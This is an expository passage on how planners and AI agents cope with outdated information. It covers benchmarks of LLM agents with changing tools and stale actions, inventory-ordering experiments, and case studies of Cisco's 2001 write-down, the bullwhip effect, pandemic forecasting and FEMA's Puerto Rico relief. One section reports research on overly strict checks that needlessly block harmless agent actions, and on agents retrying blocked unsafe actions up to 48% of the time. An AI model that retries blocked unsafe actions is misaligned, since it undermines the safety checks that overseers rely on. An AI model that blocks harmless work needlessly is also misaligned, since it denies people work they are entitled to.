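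### Tools that change

Many agents use software tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for servers to describe their tools to a language model. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked remote MCP servers weekly for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, a net loss of about 3% of the working servers per week. They also examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, 32.5% of the original tools had changed and 22.1% had disappeared. An agent could use records like these to estimate how quickly its knowledge of tools goes out of date.

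Liu and colleagues wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers, then had Claude Opus 4.5 alter the tools, one change per round, in ways based on real updates. Another model scored twelve models from 1 to 10 on how well they completed the tasks. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
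| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |

In the three strongest models, planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while badly formed tool calls didn't increase significantly. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found them all. The new description mentioned station codes, so the agent looked up one code for each city and missed the trains from other stations.

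Each run began with up-to-date tool descriptions, so the agents weren't relying on outdated memories. The scores may also be lower because the tasks suit the original tools best, since Liu and colleagues used those tools to write and screen them. GPT-5.4 also scored lower on real older versions of some servers (6.63) than on the current versions (7.56), which suggests that part of the drop comes from the match between tasks and tools.

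### The gap between check and use

An agent may see 40 units in stock, spend a minute preparing an order and then promise units that another buyer has just taken. Computer scientists call the delay between checking information and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to language-model agents. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten browser agents on pages where details such as prices, stock or layout changed during this gap. Each agent failed on at least one kind of change.

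In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) estimated from changes on the screen that about 17% of actions in ordinary desktop tasks were stale for each of the two models they tested. They cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between taking a screenshot and acting on it.

They then added a small model that monitors the screen, cancels stale actions and signals when the agent should check it again. With the larger agent, this cut the share of stale actions to 8.3%, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs. Most stale actions in these desktop tasks therefore probably slowed the agent down rather than causing it to fail.

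Checking too strictly can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On web pages that keep changing, the larger agent completed 39.5% of tasks without any check. It completed only 33.3% with an older method that cancels a click if enough of the screen has changed, because that method couldn't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that mattered. With the monitoring model, it completed 44.2%. There were only 49 tasks, with three runs each, so the exact differences are uncertain.

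Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured needless caution directly. Their simulated agents manage computer systems, with tasks such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. After an agent reads a record but before it acts, another program makes a change, which may be harmful, such as withdrawing an approval, or harmless, such as adding an audit note. The table compares three rules for blocking the agent's action.

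| Block the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

All three rules stopped every unsafe action in this test. Without a check, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, but the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so that figure isn't an estimate of how often such problems occur in practice.

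A list of conditions, like an uncertainty set, protects only against what its designers included. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that weren't on the list, such as an expired approval, and the third rule blocked none of them. Blocking on any change to the record caught three of the five.

Agents also retried blocked actions less often when they received a more specific explanation for the block. Agents that were told only that the record's version had changed tried the unsafe action again 48% of the time. The rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was. These results come from small open models, and larger ones may need less explanation.

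### Ordering stock when demand shifts

Inventory tests measure the cost of mistakes in money. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 1,320 ordering problems, 600 of them from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M. Unsold stock carries over to the next period, but holding it costs money. The score is profit as a share of what the agent would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

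They compared a standard stocking formula, a language model, and two methods that combine them. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash. The first three columns cover invented demand patterns with reliable deliveries, and the last covers all the problems.

| Method | Steady demand | Mean rises | Mean falls | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
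| Model alone | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Formula suggests, model orders | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The model adapts to shifts in demand but sometimes treats noise as a shift, so it does worse than the formula when demand is steady. When deliveries are reliable, it does best by forecasting demand and letting the formula set the order. It does better by placing the order itself when some orders never arrive, because it can infer that an order is lost and the formula can't.

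The formula is a weak baseline when demand shifts, because it averages all past demand. A method that drops old data after a change, such as the doubling window, would be a fairer comparison.

The model barely adjusts its orders to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as holding a unit for one period, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. The formula's figures were 47% and 60%. The model therefore tends to over-order when shortages are cheap, and may under-order when they are very expensive. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) also found that models often underestimated the risk of running out when demand had occasional peaks, and held too much stock when demand was symmetric.

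People can correct some of these mistakes. In a classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues showed 69 participants the model's suggested order and its reasoning, then let them decide. The participants scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.48 for the same system without a person.

Adapting is harder when several agents order from one another. In the beer game, a supply-chain exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each see only part of the chain, and deliveries take time. In the version used in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds, and the language-model agents then swung between over-reacting and under-reacting for more than ten rounds. When the agents also told each other how their orders would respond to a change in demand, the swings settled within three or four rounds and the total cost fell from \$7,300 to \$4,251.

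Some of the variation comes from the agents themselves. According to *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), their decisions can vary between runs even when demand and stock levels are identical.

### Giving the agent a set of possible worlds

The stocking formula could make such an agent explicitly cautious. The model could give a range for mean demand instead of a single forecast, and a robust rule could then choose the order, as it did for the newspaper vendor. The rule would account for the costs of shortage and surplus, so it would matter less that the model weighs these costs poorly.

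Baek and colleagues didn't test ranges, so it isn't clear whether a model's ranges would contain the true mean often enough to be useful. The small models that Zheng and colleagues tested give reason for doubt. They put their confidence in the top tenth of the scale for 87% of their proposals, and that confidence was little better than chance at predicting which actions were safe.

When there is no formula, the agent could sample several descriptions of the world. Before a delivery, for example, it could write ten descriptions of how the roads may look now, given the age of its map. It would then predict the result of taking each route under each description and choose the route whose worst predicted result is best.

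If each of the ten accounts independently had a 20% chance of including a closed bridge, at least one would include it 89% of the time. But accounts from the same model may all omit the same possibilities. GPT-4o mini failed all 400 false-premise questions in *STALE*, so ten accounts from it might all contain the same mistake. A single absurd account, like the meteor in the earlier example, could also determine the choice. None of the tests described here tried this method.

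Age limits on facts are simpler. The agent would store a date and an expected rate of change with each fact, and recheck the fact when the expected loss from using it exceeds the loss from checking. If 3% of working MCP servers fail each week and the loss from a check is a fifth of the loss from relying on a dead server, the agent should recheck a server about seven weeks after last seeing it work.

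But an age limit wouldn't catch the broken leg, which makes even yesterday's note about cycling out of date. The agent would also need to revise related notes when new information arrives, as CUPMem does. When CUPMem can't determine the current value, it marks the fact as unknown and stops the agent from relying on the old value. A robust planner could also look for an action that works for every plausible value. Taking the bus, for instance, may suit the user whether or not they can cycle. *STALE* doesn't test this approach, which might make the agent's suggestions less useful when nothing has changed.

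To find out, researchers could use matched cases like those of Zheng and colleagues, some with a change that matters and some without. They would also need to assign a penalty to each wrong action, each check and each needless delay, and vary how often changes occur.

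## Case records: supply chains that trusted old forecasts or over-corrected

Company records show the actual size of the kind of mistakes that those tests could only score. They include managers' forecasts, the stock the managers bought and the losses later reported. They can't show how a more cautious plan would have turned out, so any estimate of that depends on its assumptions.

### Cisco in 2001

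Cisco makes routers and switches, which direct internet traffic. Its sales rose from \$8.5 billion in the 1998 financial year to \$18.9 billion in 2000, and its managers planned for more growth. Parts were scarce, and Cisco (2001) explains in its annual report that it stocked up on those with long delivery times and committed to buying more, based on its demand forecasts. Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 27, 2001* (2001) shows that total inventory doubled in six months, from \$1.2 billion to \$2.5 billion, while raw materials rose from \$145 million to \$941 million.

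Demand then collapsed, and sales fell by 30% in one quarter, from \$6.75 billion to \$4.73 billion. Cisco (2001) reported a net loss of \$2.69 billion for that quarter, including a charge of \$2.25 billion for excess inventory. Some press reports put the charge at \$2.5 billion, which was the estimate Cisco (2001) had published three weeks earlier. The company later reversed \$187 million of the charge, leaving a net cost of about \$2.06 billion.

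By July 2001, Cisco had used about a quarter of the money it had set aside. Orders it had not yet received turned out to be cheaper to undo than purchases already in its warehouses. Cisco recovered 39% of the amount reserved for purchase commitments, mostly by settling with suppliers for less than expected, but only 24% of the amount reserved for the stock it had scrapped, sold or used.

In autumn 2000, Solectron, which built equipment for Cisco and its rivals, could see a glut coming, according to Dataquest's *Why the Supply Chain Broke Down*, a reprint from BusinessWeek. Each big customer expected explosive growth, but Solectron supplied all of them and knew their forecasts couldn't all come true. The Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001) reports that large buyers such as Sprint and WorldCom cut their spending in December.

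Cisco's own orders were a later warning sign. Bookings in November were still more than 70% above the previous year's. In eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001), chief executive John Chambers says that growth turned negative in January. Yet he projected 50% growth until 6 February and then cut the projection only to 30%, according to Dataquest's *Cisco's Comeback*.

Managers could therefore have had doubts in the autumn and strong evidence by January. But Solectron's officials described their foresight only after the slump had begun, when it was easier to tell which signs had mattered. Cisco had recently been wrong in the other direction. A former vice president told the Los Angeles Times that in late 1999 the company expected orders to fall because of the Y2K software bug. Orders rose instead, some customers waited months for deliveries, and Cisco overcompensated by building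 up stock.

### Software, incentives or an unforeseeable slump

Chambers compared the slump to a 100-year flood and told analysts, "We never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude." The whole industry suffered, and strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell* lists losses at Ericsson and Motorola and thousands of layoffs at Nortel. But Cisco had grown for a decade, so no one could tell from its records how often such a slump occurs. A model fitted to those years would have given one a probability near zero.

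Other accounts blame Cisco's software. *The Telecommunication Industry*, an MIT thesis, summarises the argument that Cisco's systems couldn't distinguish real demand from forecasts that sales staff had inflated to protect themselves against shortages. The Register (2001) drew a parallel with Marconi, a British telecoms company whose insiders partly blamed reporting software that had failed to keep up with change. The parallel is weak evidence about Cisco, whose systems could close its books within hours.

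Duplicate orders are a more specific explanation. Cisco was quoting 26-week delivery times, so some customers ordered the same equipment from two or three distributors, planning to cancel the rest when one order arrived. In MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*, Erica Plambeck of Stanford argues that Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if it had recognised these duplicates.

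Plambeck and Mor Armony modelled a manufacturer with two distributors. If the manufacturer counts duplicate orders as real, it overestimates demand. If it then counts the cancellations as lost sales, it also overestimates how many customers refuse to wait. Both mistakes can make extra capacity look worthwhile. In one example, the manufacturer chose a capacity 20% above the best level, though in other cases such errors led it to choose too little. Plambeck calls the model stylised, and it doesn't estimate how much of Cisco's write-down came from duplicate orders.

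On this account, Cisco's model was misspecified as well as out of date. It counted each order as a separate customer, so newer order data wouldn't have corrected the error.

*Why Cisco Fell*, written by consultants, puts much of the blame on outsourcing contracts. Cisco wanted to change its orders at short notice, while the manufacturers wanted firm commitments and earned their money by marking up parts. The MIT thesis adds that suppliers had little reason to question Cisco's forecasts. Solectron did doubt its customers' forecasts, but the customers told it to keep producing and promised to pay for any excess. Solectron ended up with \$4.7 billion of inventory because it couldn't stop orders from its 4,000 suppliers in time.

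These explanations are compatible. The slump reduced demand, duplicate orders had hidden how much real demand there was, and the contracts gave suppliers a reason to keep building. None of the accounts divides the \$2.25 billion among these causes. According to the thesis, at least one supplier, the chipmaker Xilinx, planned for a wider range of events by adding debt levels and economic spending to a forecasting method based on Cisco's. Cisco objected that the world economy was too complex for such conclusions.

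### What caution would have cost Cisco

Suppose Cisco had bought only half of what became surplus. In the slump, it would have saved about \$1.03 billion. If the boom had continued, it would have been short of parts worth the same amount. In the quarter before the slump, Cisco earned \$1.61 of gross margin per dollar of production cost, so the shortage would have cost it up to \$1.66 billion in margin.

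If every customer facing a delay had gone elsewhere, the smaller purchase would have been better only if the chance of a slump was above 62%. If three quarters of them had waited, the threshold would have been 29%. Cisco's \$3.8 billion backlog in October 2000 suggests many customers would wait, although it included duplicate orders. Buying heavily may therefore have been a reasonable gamble in the autumn, but it was much harder to justify by late January.

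A right to cancel might have been cheaper protection. If suppliers had charged 10% for the option to cancel half of the surplus, Cisco would have paid about \$103 million whatever happened and avoided \$1.03 billion of purchases in a slump. The option would have been worth buying if the chance of a slump was above 10%. With parts in short supply, though, suppliers might have refused or charged much more.

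### Why orders swing more than sales

Orders can vary more than sales, a pattern called the bullwhip effect, even if nobody places duplicate orders. Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales by averaging the last $p$ weeks, and keeps enough goods in stock and on order to cover expected sales over the delivery time of $L$ weeks.

If the shop sells one extra unit this week, it orders a replacement. Its forecast also rises by $1/p$, so it orders another $L/p$ units to cover the delivery time. After $p$ weeks, the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders $L/p$ less. If $d_t$ is sales in week $t$, the order is

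$$q_t=\left(1+\frac Lp\right)d_{t-1}-\frac Lp\,d_{t-1-p}.$$

If sales are independent from week to week and always have the same variance, then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(d)}=\left(1+\frac Lp\right)^2+\left(\frac Lp\right)^2=1+\frac{2L}{p}+\frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

*Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) gives this as a lower bound. Orders vary even more if the shop also changes its safety stock when recent sales look more or less variable. With a delivery time of four weeks and a ten-week average, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12.

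At the newsstand, the best averaging windows were 39 periods for slow drift, 10 for moderate drift and 2 for fast drift. According to the formula, with a delivery time of four periods, those windows make the variance of orders 1.2, 2.1 and 13 times that of sales. A buyer that discards old data quickly may therefore forecast its customers' demand better but place orders that are much harder for its suppliers to predict.

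Each further link in the chain adds to the effect. Suppose a wholesaler and a manufacturer follow the same rule as the shop, with a four-week delivery time and a ten-week average, but forecast from the orders they receive. The manufacturer's orders for parts then have 13.5 times the variance of the shop's sales. If all three forecast from the shop's sales instead, the multiple falls to 6.3. Sharing sales data helps a lot, but the variance still grows because each firm has to cover its own delivery time.

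Orders exaggerate a lasting fall in sales in the same way. If the shop's sales drop from 100 to 70 a week and stay there, it orders 58 a week for about ten weeks. The wholesaler orders 41 and the manufacturer 18. A parts maker that judged final demand by the manufacturer's orders would think demand had fallen by 82% instead of 30%.

*Bullwhip Effect on SC* (2016) describes a grocery supply chain where factories, distributors and shops all stockpiled because they were unsure of demand. It cites industry reports estimating that the chain could gain \$30 billion by removing its inefficiencies.

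### How prudent buyers can cause a shortage

Suppose ten shops each sell 100 units a week, and their supplier can make 1,100 a week. After hearing of possible delays, each shop decides to hold two more weeks' worth of stock. Together they want 2,000 extra units, but the supplier can spare only 100 a week, so filling the orders takes 20 weeks. Customers are buying no more than before, yet every shop sees late deliveries and has reason to want even more stock.

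Rationing makes this worse. Suppose the factory can ship only 800 units this week and divides them among ten shops in proportion to their orders. If each shop orders the 100 units it needs, each gets 80. A single shop can get its full 100 by ordering 129, which leaves the others with 78. If all ten order 129, each gets 80 again, but the factory now has orders for 1,290 units and may build capacity that nobody needs.

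Hau Lee, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), says that all levels of Cisco's supply chain placed extra orders as a buffer, which led Cisco to inflate its own inventory.

Each shop's plan may be robust if the supplier's capacity and the other shops' orders don't change in response to it. If they do, the shop's precautions change the conditions it was preparing for. This could be a particular problem if many companies used ordering agents built on the same language model, because the agents would probably respond to the same news in the same way at the same time.

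### The pandemic in 2020

Retail forecasting models assume that future buying will resemble past buying, usually with adjustments for the season, prices and promotions. In March 2020, lockdowns broke that assumption within weeks. *Post-script*, by Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, updates their review of retail forecasting, published the year before, to cover the pandemic and new research on machine learning. It lists structural change and instability among its subjects.

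Emergency departments forecast patient numbers from past patterns, much as retailers forecast demand. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* compared four forecasting methods at four emergency departments. The average error was 3.9% in the 23 months before the pandemic, 15.2% during it and 6.5% in the 14 months afterwards. A planner who had set a safety margin from the pre-pandemic errors would have needed one about four times as large during the pandemic.

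During the pandemic, shops could see the change in their sales almost immediately, but it was harder to tell how long it would last and which old records would become useful again. The theory of drifting data suggests dropping records from before a sudden break, but those records may contain the only evidence of normal seasonal patterns. *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises*, a study of a Turkish women's clothing retailer, argues for combining crisis data with data from normal periods, because pandemic data alone may not capture enough of the pattern.

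The cost of a robust plan would have depended on the product. Suppose a shop loses 30 cents when it misses a sale of pasta and 3 cents when it keeps an unsold packet for another few months. An extra packet is then worth buying if the chance of selling it soon is above 9%. For a summer dress that earns \$30 if it sells and loses \$30 if it doesn't, the chance has to be above 50%.

Carmakers made the opposite mistake from Cisco when they expected weak sales in 2020 and cut their chip orders. By the time demand recovered, chipmakers had committed the capacity to other customers, and the carmakers couldn't get it back. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Prepare for the Bullwhip's Sting* describes how the boom in demand led to shortages of both chips and cars. Demand for homes and building materials had rebounded by mid-2020, so carmakers had some evidence that this wouldn't be an ordinary recession.

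Keeping the chip orders might have been cheap protection. In an invented example, a carmaker that normally builds 100,000 cars a quarter expects to build only 50,000. Each car needs \$400 of chips and earns \$5,000. Keeping all the orders would leave \$20 million of surplus chips if sales stayed low, while cancelling half would lose \$250 million in earnings if sales recovered. Even if the surplus chips were worthless, keeping the orders would be better if the chance of recovery were above about 7%.

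The thresholds are so different because the companies stood to lose different things. Cisco risked being left with a warehouse of expensive equipment and parts that would soon be obsolete, while a carmaker risked losing a whole car for lack of a cheap part. But carmakers may have been short of cash while their factories were closed, and if they had all kept their orders, the electronics companies that wanted chips would have had fewer.

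### The over-correction of 2021 and 2022

After these shortages, many companies switched from "just-in-time" stock, which covers only current orders, to "just-in-case" stock, which also covers delays. They expected deliveries to remain unreliable and people to keep buying goods at the new rate. Part of that demand was temporary, because pandemic restrictions had moved spending from services to goods. US retail sales, excluding restaurants and cars, were more than 15% higher in 2021 than in 2019.

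On 7 April 2022, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, published *Could Supply Chain Overcorrection Result in Excess Inventories?* It warns that when many firms build up stocks at once, suppliers may mistake the extra orders for stronger consumer demand. If consumer demand then eases, firms may sell off their surplus at the same time and push prices down.

The usual measure of excess stock, inventory relative to sales, was misleading at the time. It made retailers' inventories look low because, as the OCC points out, the boom had inflated sales. For example, a shop that used to hold 100 units and sell 50 a month had two months of stock. If it now holds 130 and sells 75 a month, it seems to have only 1.7 months of stock, but it will have 2.6 months when sales return to 50.

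Target, a large US retailer, soon had this problem. Its inventory in the first quarter of 2022 was 43% higher than a year earlier, according to Crain's Detroit Business' *John Taylor on supply chain bullwhip effect* (2022). The company promised to cut prices and accept lower profit margins to clear the surplus. Taylor, a supply-chain professor, called the outcome "just as predictable as the setting sun", though he said this afterward.

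The OCC's warning came too late to prevent most of that, because shops order such goods months ahead. There had been an earlier warning in the lumber market. A lumber shortage turned into a glut in May and June 2021, when other building components became the bottleneck, and lumber prices crashed.

Extra stock made companies robust to late deliveries but more vulnerable to a fall in demand. They had replaced a model that was out of date in 2020 with one that fitted 2021 but was soon out of date too. In robust optimisation terms, their uncertainty set included the late deliveries they had just experienced but not a fall in demand.

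A more robust plan would have delayed some decisions. Suppose a shop is about to add 43 units to a stock of 100. Each unit costs 70 and sells for 100 in normal times or 50 in a clearance sale. The shop could instead buy 20 now and pay a fee of 5 per unit for the right to buy the other 23 later. The fee would total 115, and if demand fell, the shop would avoid a loss of 20 on each of the 23 units, or 460. The fee is worth paying if the chance of demand falling is above 25%. But in 2021 ships were queuing outside ports, so goods ordered later might have arrived after the season ended.

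### Which cases leave records

Famous failures are a biased sample because journalists and researchers choose cases like Cisco for the size of the loss. Ten years after Cisco's write-down, INFORMS's *'Shareholder engagement' keys analytics teams' success at Cisco* (2011) still gave it as one reason for visiting the company's analysts. Such cases show that an outdated forecast can cost billions, but not how often bold plans fail or whether cautious ones do better on average.

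Suppose there is a slump one year in ten. A bold company earns 2 more than a cautious one in each of the nine normal years and loses 15 more in the slump, so it ends the decade 3 ahead. But someone who studied only write-downs would see only bold companies and might conclude that caution is always more profitable.

Accounting adds to the bias. When Cisco had too much stock, it had to report the expected loss, but a company's accounts don't show the sales it missed by having too little. Such shortages become public mainly when they are very large. *Why Cisco Fell* describes how Compaq used an "inventory-less" strategy for a new handheld computer. Compaq expected to sell about 7,000 a month, but demand was closer to 100,000, and it had unfilled orders for 600,000 to 700,000. At the retail price of \$499, those orders were worth roughly \$300 million to \$350 million, though some may have been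 duplicates.

Cisco may have benefited greatly from its boldness. Scott Cleland, a market researcher quoted by eWeek, called the company's whole philosophy a gamble on growth that had worked extraordinarily well for a long time. If a more cautious Cisco had lost 8% of its sales from 1998 to 2000 because it ran short of stock, it would have given up about as much gross margin as the surplus later cost it. That lost margin would be the price of robustness over several good years, though we can't tell from the filings whether 8% is realistic.

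Warnings are also easy to select in hindsight. The OCC's warning is better evidence than Taylor's remark because it came before the surplus was widely known. But MIT Sloan Management Review's warning about the bullwhip effect also raised the prospect of a global recession, and the United States didn't have a recession in 2022 or 2023. A planner that acted on every such warning would have taken some unnecessary precautions.

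A fairer study would choose a group of companies before looking at their results, then compare their forecasts, stock, write-downs and missed sales over many years. Inquiries into relief operations may also leave out the ones that went well, if they mostly follow failures. Companies that use ordering agents could collect better evidence by having each agent log its forecast, the age of its data and the order it would have placed without extra caution. They could then estimate what the caution cost in ordinary weeks and saved in bad ones, although customers who find an empty shelf and leave would still be hard to count.

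## Case records: disaster relief under outdated information

Relief agencies face many of the same planning problems as companies, but their shortages leave people without food, water or shelter. Government inspectors audit some of their work in detail, including the response to two hurricanes in Puerto Rico in 2017. Hurricane Irma passed just north of the island on 6 September, and Hurricane Maria made landfall two weeks later. Maria left all 3.7 million residents without electricity and put 95% of the cell towers out of service.

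The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to supply almost the whole island. The Inspector General of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), audited 11,883 shipments of basic supplies. The audit, *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (DHS OIG, 2020), found that FEMA lost track of 4,462 of them, or about 38%. Their contents, nearly all meals and water, were worth an estimated \$257 million.

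Supplies that reached the Puerto Rican government's distribution sites took an average of 69 days to get there. The trip from the mainland to the island took about 13 of those days. The supplies then sat in FEMA's custody on the island for about 48 days, and the final transfer took another week. Of the 97 million litres of water that FEMA shipped by April 2018, only 37% reached those sites.

The 69-day average includes goods that FEMA shipped months after the storm, so most people didn't wait that long for food. In the 30 of 78 municipalities that answered a survey, the first food and water arrived after about ten days. Only eight of the 30 got enough water in that delivery, and only six got enough food. Within four weeks, 76% were getting enough food.

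### How FEMA lost track of its supplies

The problems began before the goods left the mainland. FEMA's headquarters recorded orders late or not at all, so staff at the port of Jacksonville, Florida, often didn't know what was coming until it arrived.

FEMA could have followed the containers with satellite trackers, but it didn't make full use of them for more than 75% of shipments to Puerto Rico and 96% of shipments within it. Staff didn't record the trackers' numbers in the logistics system or make sure the trackers worked. Stacked containers also blocked the signal.

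At Jacksonville, the shipping contractor broke the seals on containers and repacked the goods to save space. Its new cargo lists just said "relief supplies", so nobody could tell from the paperwork which containers held water. DHS OIG estimates from the data that about 1,000 containers may never have left the port, while FEMA staff there put the number above 1,500. FEMA didn't require the contractor to prove it had delivered the goods. When the inspectors asked for the papers on 90 shipments, FEMA had none for 86.

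FEMA disputes the conclusion, saying that it eventually accounted for all but 19 of 9,775 containers and that those 19 held goods worth \$303,000. The inspectors reply that the search took several months, that some containers were empty or held something else, and that finding a container doesn't mean finding its original contents.

Both figures may be roughly right, because they measure different things. FEMA's figure is the small amount still missing at the end, so it doesn't count delays, such as water needed in October turning up in January. The inspectors' figure is the amount FEMA couldn't locate from its records.

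### An outdated picture and a wrong forecast

FEMA also made forecasting mistakes, which need a different remedy. In its plans, FEMA expected a disaster to cut power to 73% of the island (GCN, 2018) and to damage only part of it (Axios, *FEMA report concludes agency wasn't prepared for Hurricane Maria*, 2018). Schwartz reports in *FEMA Report Acknowledges Failures in Puerto Rico Disaster Response* that FEMA had 695 generators in stock when Maria hit and just 31 on the island three days later. It eventually installed more than 2,000. A robust plan whose uncertainty set included a total blackout would probably have put more generators on the island in advance.

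Such a plan wouldn't have found the missing containers. FEMA's records didn't show where its goods currently were. A more pessimistic forecast would have led it to order more, which could have made the delays worse. Suppose a depot can send out 100 containers a day, in order of arrival, and already has 4,800 waiting. A new container waits 48 days. Ordering another 1,000 raises the wait to 58 days and gets nothing to anyone sooner. Something similar happened at Jacksonville, where orders exceeded the available storage and FEMA had to open two overflow sites and divert goods elsewhere.

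Tracking would have helped more, because with accurate records FEMA could have sent water from the nearest full container and stopped ordering goods it already had. The audit doesn't estimate how many of the 48 days this would have saved, and damaged roads would still have caused delays.

FEMA also had poor information about the island itself. A week after the storm, it didn't know the condition of more than half of the water treatment plants and nearly half of the hospitals, according to ABC11. Assuming the worst doesn't solve this either. A planner that assumes every hospital has lost power still can't tell which ones should get the 31 generators until someone visits or calls them.

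An AI agent in charge of such an operation could apply the age limits described earlier to each container's last confirmed position.

### Late supplies and costly surpluses

Supplies can arrive late even when the forecast is good. In 2005, forecasters accurately predicted Hurricane Katrina's strength and landfall 48 hours ahead, and the authorities placed more supplies in advance than ever before. But *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Song and Eksioglu, 2020) recounts that critics said FEMA hadn't prepared enough and that supplies reached people too late. A better storm forecast would have done little to speed up distribution.

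FEMA made the opposite mistake after Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas in August 2017. It overestimated the number of manufactured homes it needed by nearly 2,600, and had to buy, transport and store the extra homes. According to DHS OIG's *Success of Future Disaster Response and Recovery Efforts Depends on FEMA* (2021), better management of the programme would have freed about \$182 million for other uses. If all of that came from the surplus, each unneeded home cost about \$70,000.

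The inspectors blame this on weak financial control and incomplete records. They don't describe the extra homes as a deliberate safety margin, so this may not have been the result of caution. A planner could reasonably buy some spare homes after a storm that damaged or destroyed about 200,000, but it should know how many it is buying as a safety margin.

### When to send supplies towards a storm

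When a storm approaches, planners can send supplies early, using a poor forecast, or wait for a better one. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (Kilb, Bienstock and Newman, 2026) works through this choice for Typhoon Noru, which hit the Philippines on 25 September 2022. Between 49 hours and one hour before landfall, the predicted landing point moved about 70 miles, and the forecast cone, the area where the storm might go, narrowed from about 220 miles to 110.

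Their method has three steps:

1. It chooses where to store supplies if the storm follows its most likely path, with a penalty for places that the storm may hit.
2. It keeps those stores fixed and calculates what would happen if the storm landed in any of five zones. Stores inside the storm's path become unusable.
3. It weights the results by the forecast probabilities and compares possible times for sending the supplies.

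The table shows results for water from the United States, which takes 24 hours to reach the stores. The score adds the hours needed to finish deliveries, the hours by which supplies miss the storm's arrival, and the percentage of unmet demand. A lower score is better.

| Sent before landfall | Time to finish deliveries | Hours late | Unmet demand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 hours | 106 hours | 0 | 29% | 135 |
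| 37 hours | 98 hours | 0 | 28% | 127 |
| 25 hours | 75 hours | 0 | 20% | 96 |
| 13 hours | 71 hours | 11 | 15% | 97 |
| 1 hour | 66 hours | 23 | 9% | 98 |

Waiting from 49 to 25 hours before landfall is an easy decision, because the forecast improves and the water still arrives in time. After that, waiting for a better forecast makes the water arrive later.

The last three scores are so close that the best time depends on how the planner weighs hours against unmet demand. In the table, one percentage point of unmet demand counts as one hour. If it counted as more than about 1.3 hours, the best choice would change from 25 hours before landfall to one hour before. But the score also counts every hour of delay equally, and a planner who thinks the first day without water is especially dangerous might still send water 25 hours before landfall. Kilb and colleagues leave these weights to the people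 in charge.

Waiting does less harm when supplies have a shorter journey. Shelter supplies from Australia take only 12 hours to arrive, and sending them 13 hours before landfall was better on both time and unmet demand than sending them earlier. If the water also took 12 hours, sending it at 13 hours would score about 86, better than any option in the table. Moving a warehouse closer can therefore help as much as improving the forecast.

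These numbers come from a model of a single storm. Kilb and colleagues used forecasts from before landfall, so the plan doesn't benefit from hindsight. But they estimated demand from population and didn't compare those estimates with what people needed. The value of waiting also varies by region, because 48-hour errors in predicted storm paths can be nearly twice as large in the western Pacific as in the Atlantic.

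### Roads that may close

Kilb and colleagues recommend a probabilistic model if the planner trusts the probabilities and can accept the variation in results. They recommend a robust model if nobody can estimate the probabilities well, or if an unlikely outcome would be catastrophic. An average is also less useful to a relief agency than to a shop, since big disasters are rare and later results may never make up for a bad one.

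A storm's path suits the probabilistic approach because forecasters publish the chance that the storm will strike each area. Road closures are harder to predict because flooding depends on local rainfall, drainage, debris and maintenance, and planners seldom have enough data to give each road a probability.

The tutorial therefore sets a planner against a simulated opponent on the roads around Manila. The planner chooses the quickest routes, the opponent penalizes the use of the busiest road links, and the planner chooses again. After three rounds, the busiest link carried 22 trucks instead of 31, and traffic along the main northern corridor had fallen by 65%.

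The safer plan delivered less at first, but both plans finished about 90% of deliveries within 350 to 400 minutes. The safer plan slowed deliveries only slightly because the area has other usable roads. It would slow them much more where the only alternative is a long detour. Kilb and colleagues measured how evenly the trucks were spread out, but not how many would have arrived after a road closed, so the size of the safer plan's benefit is less certain than the size of the slowdown.

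### Supplies placed before the season

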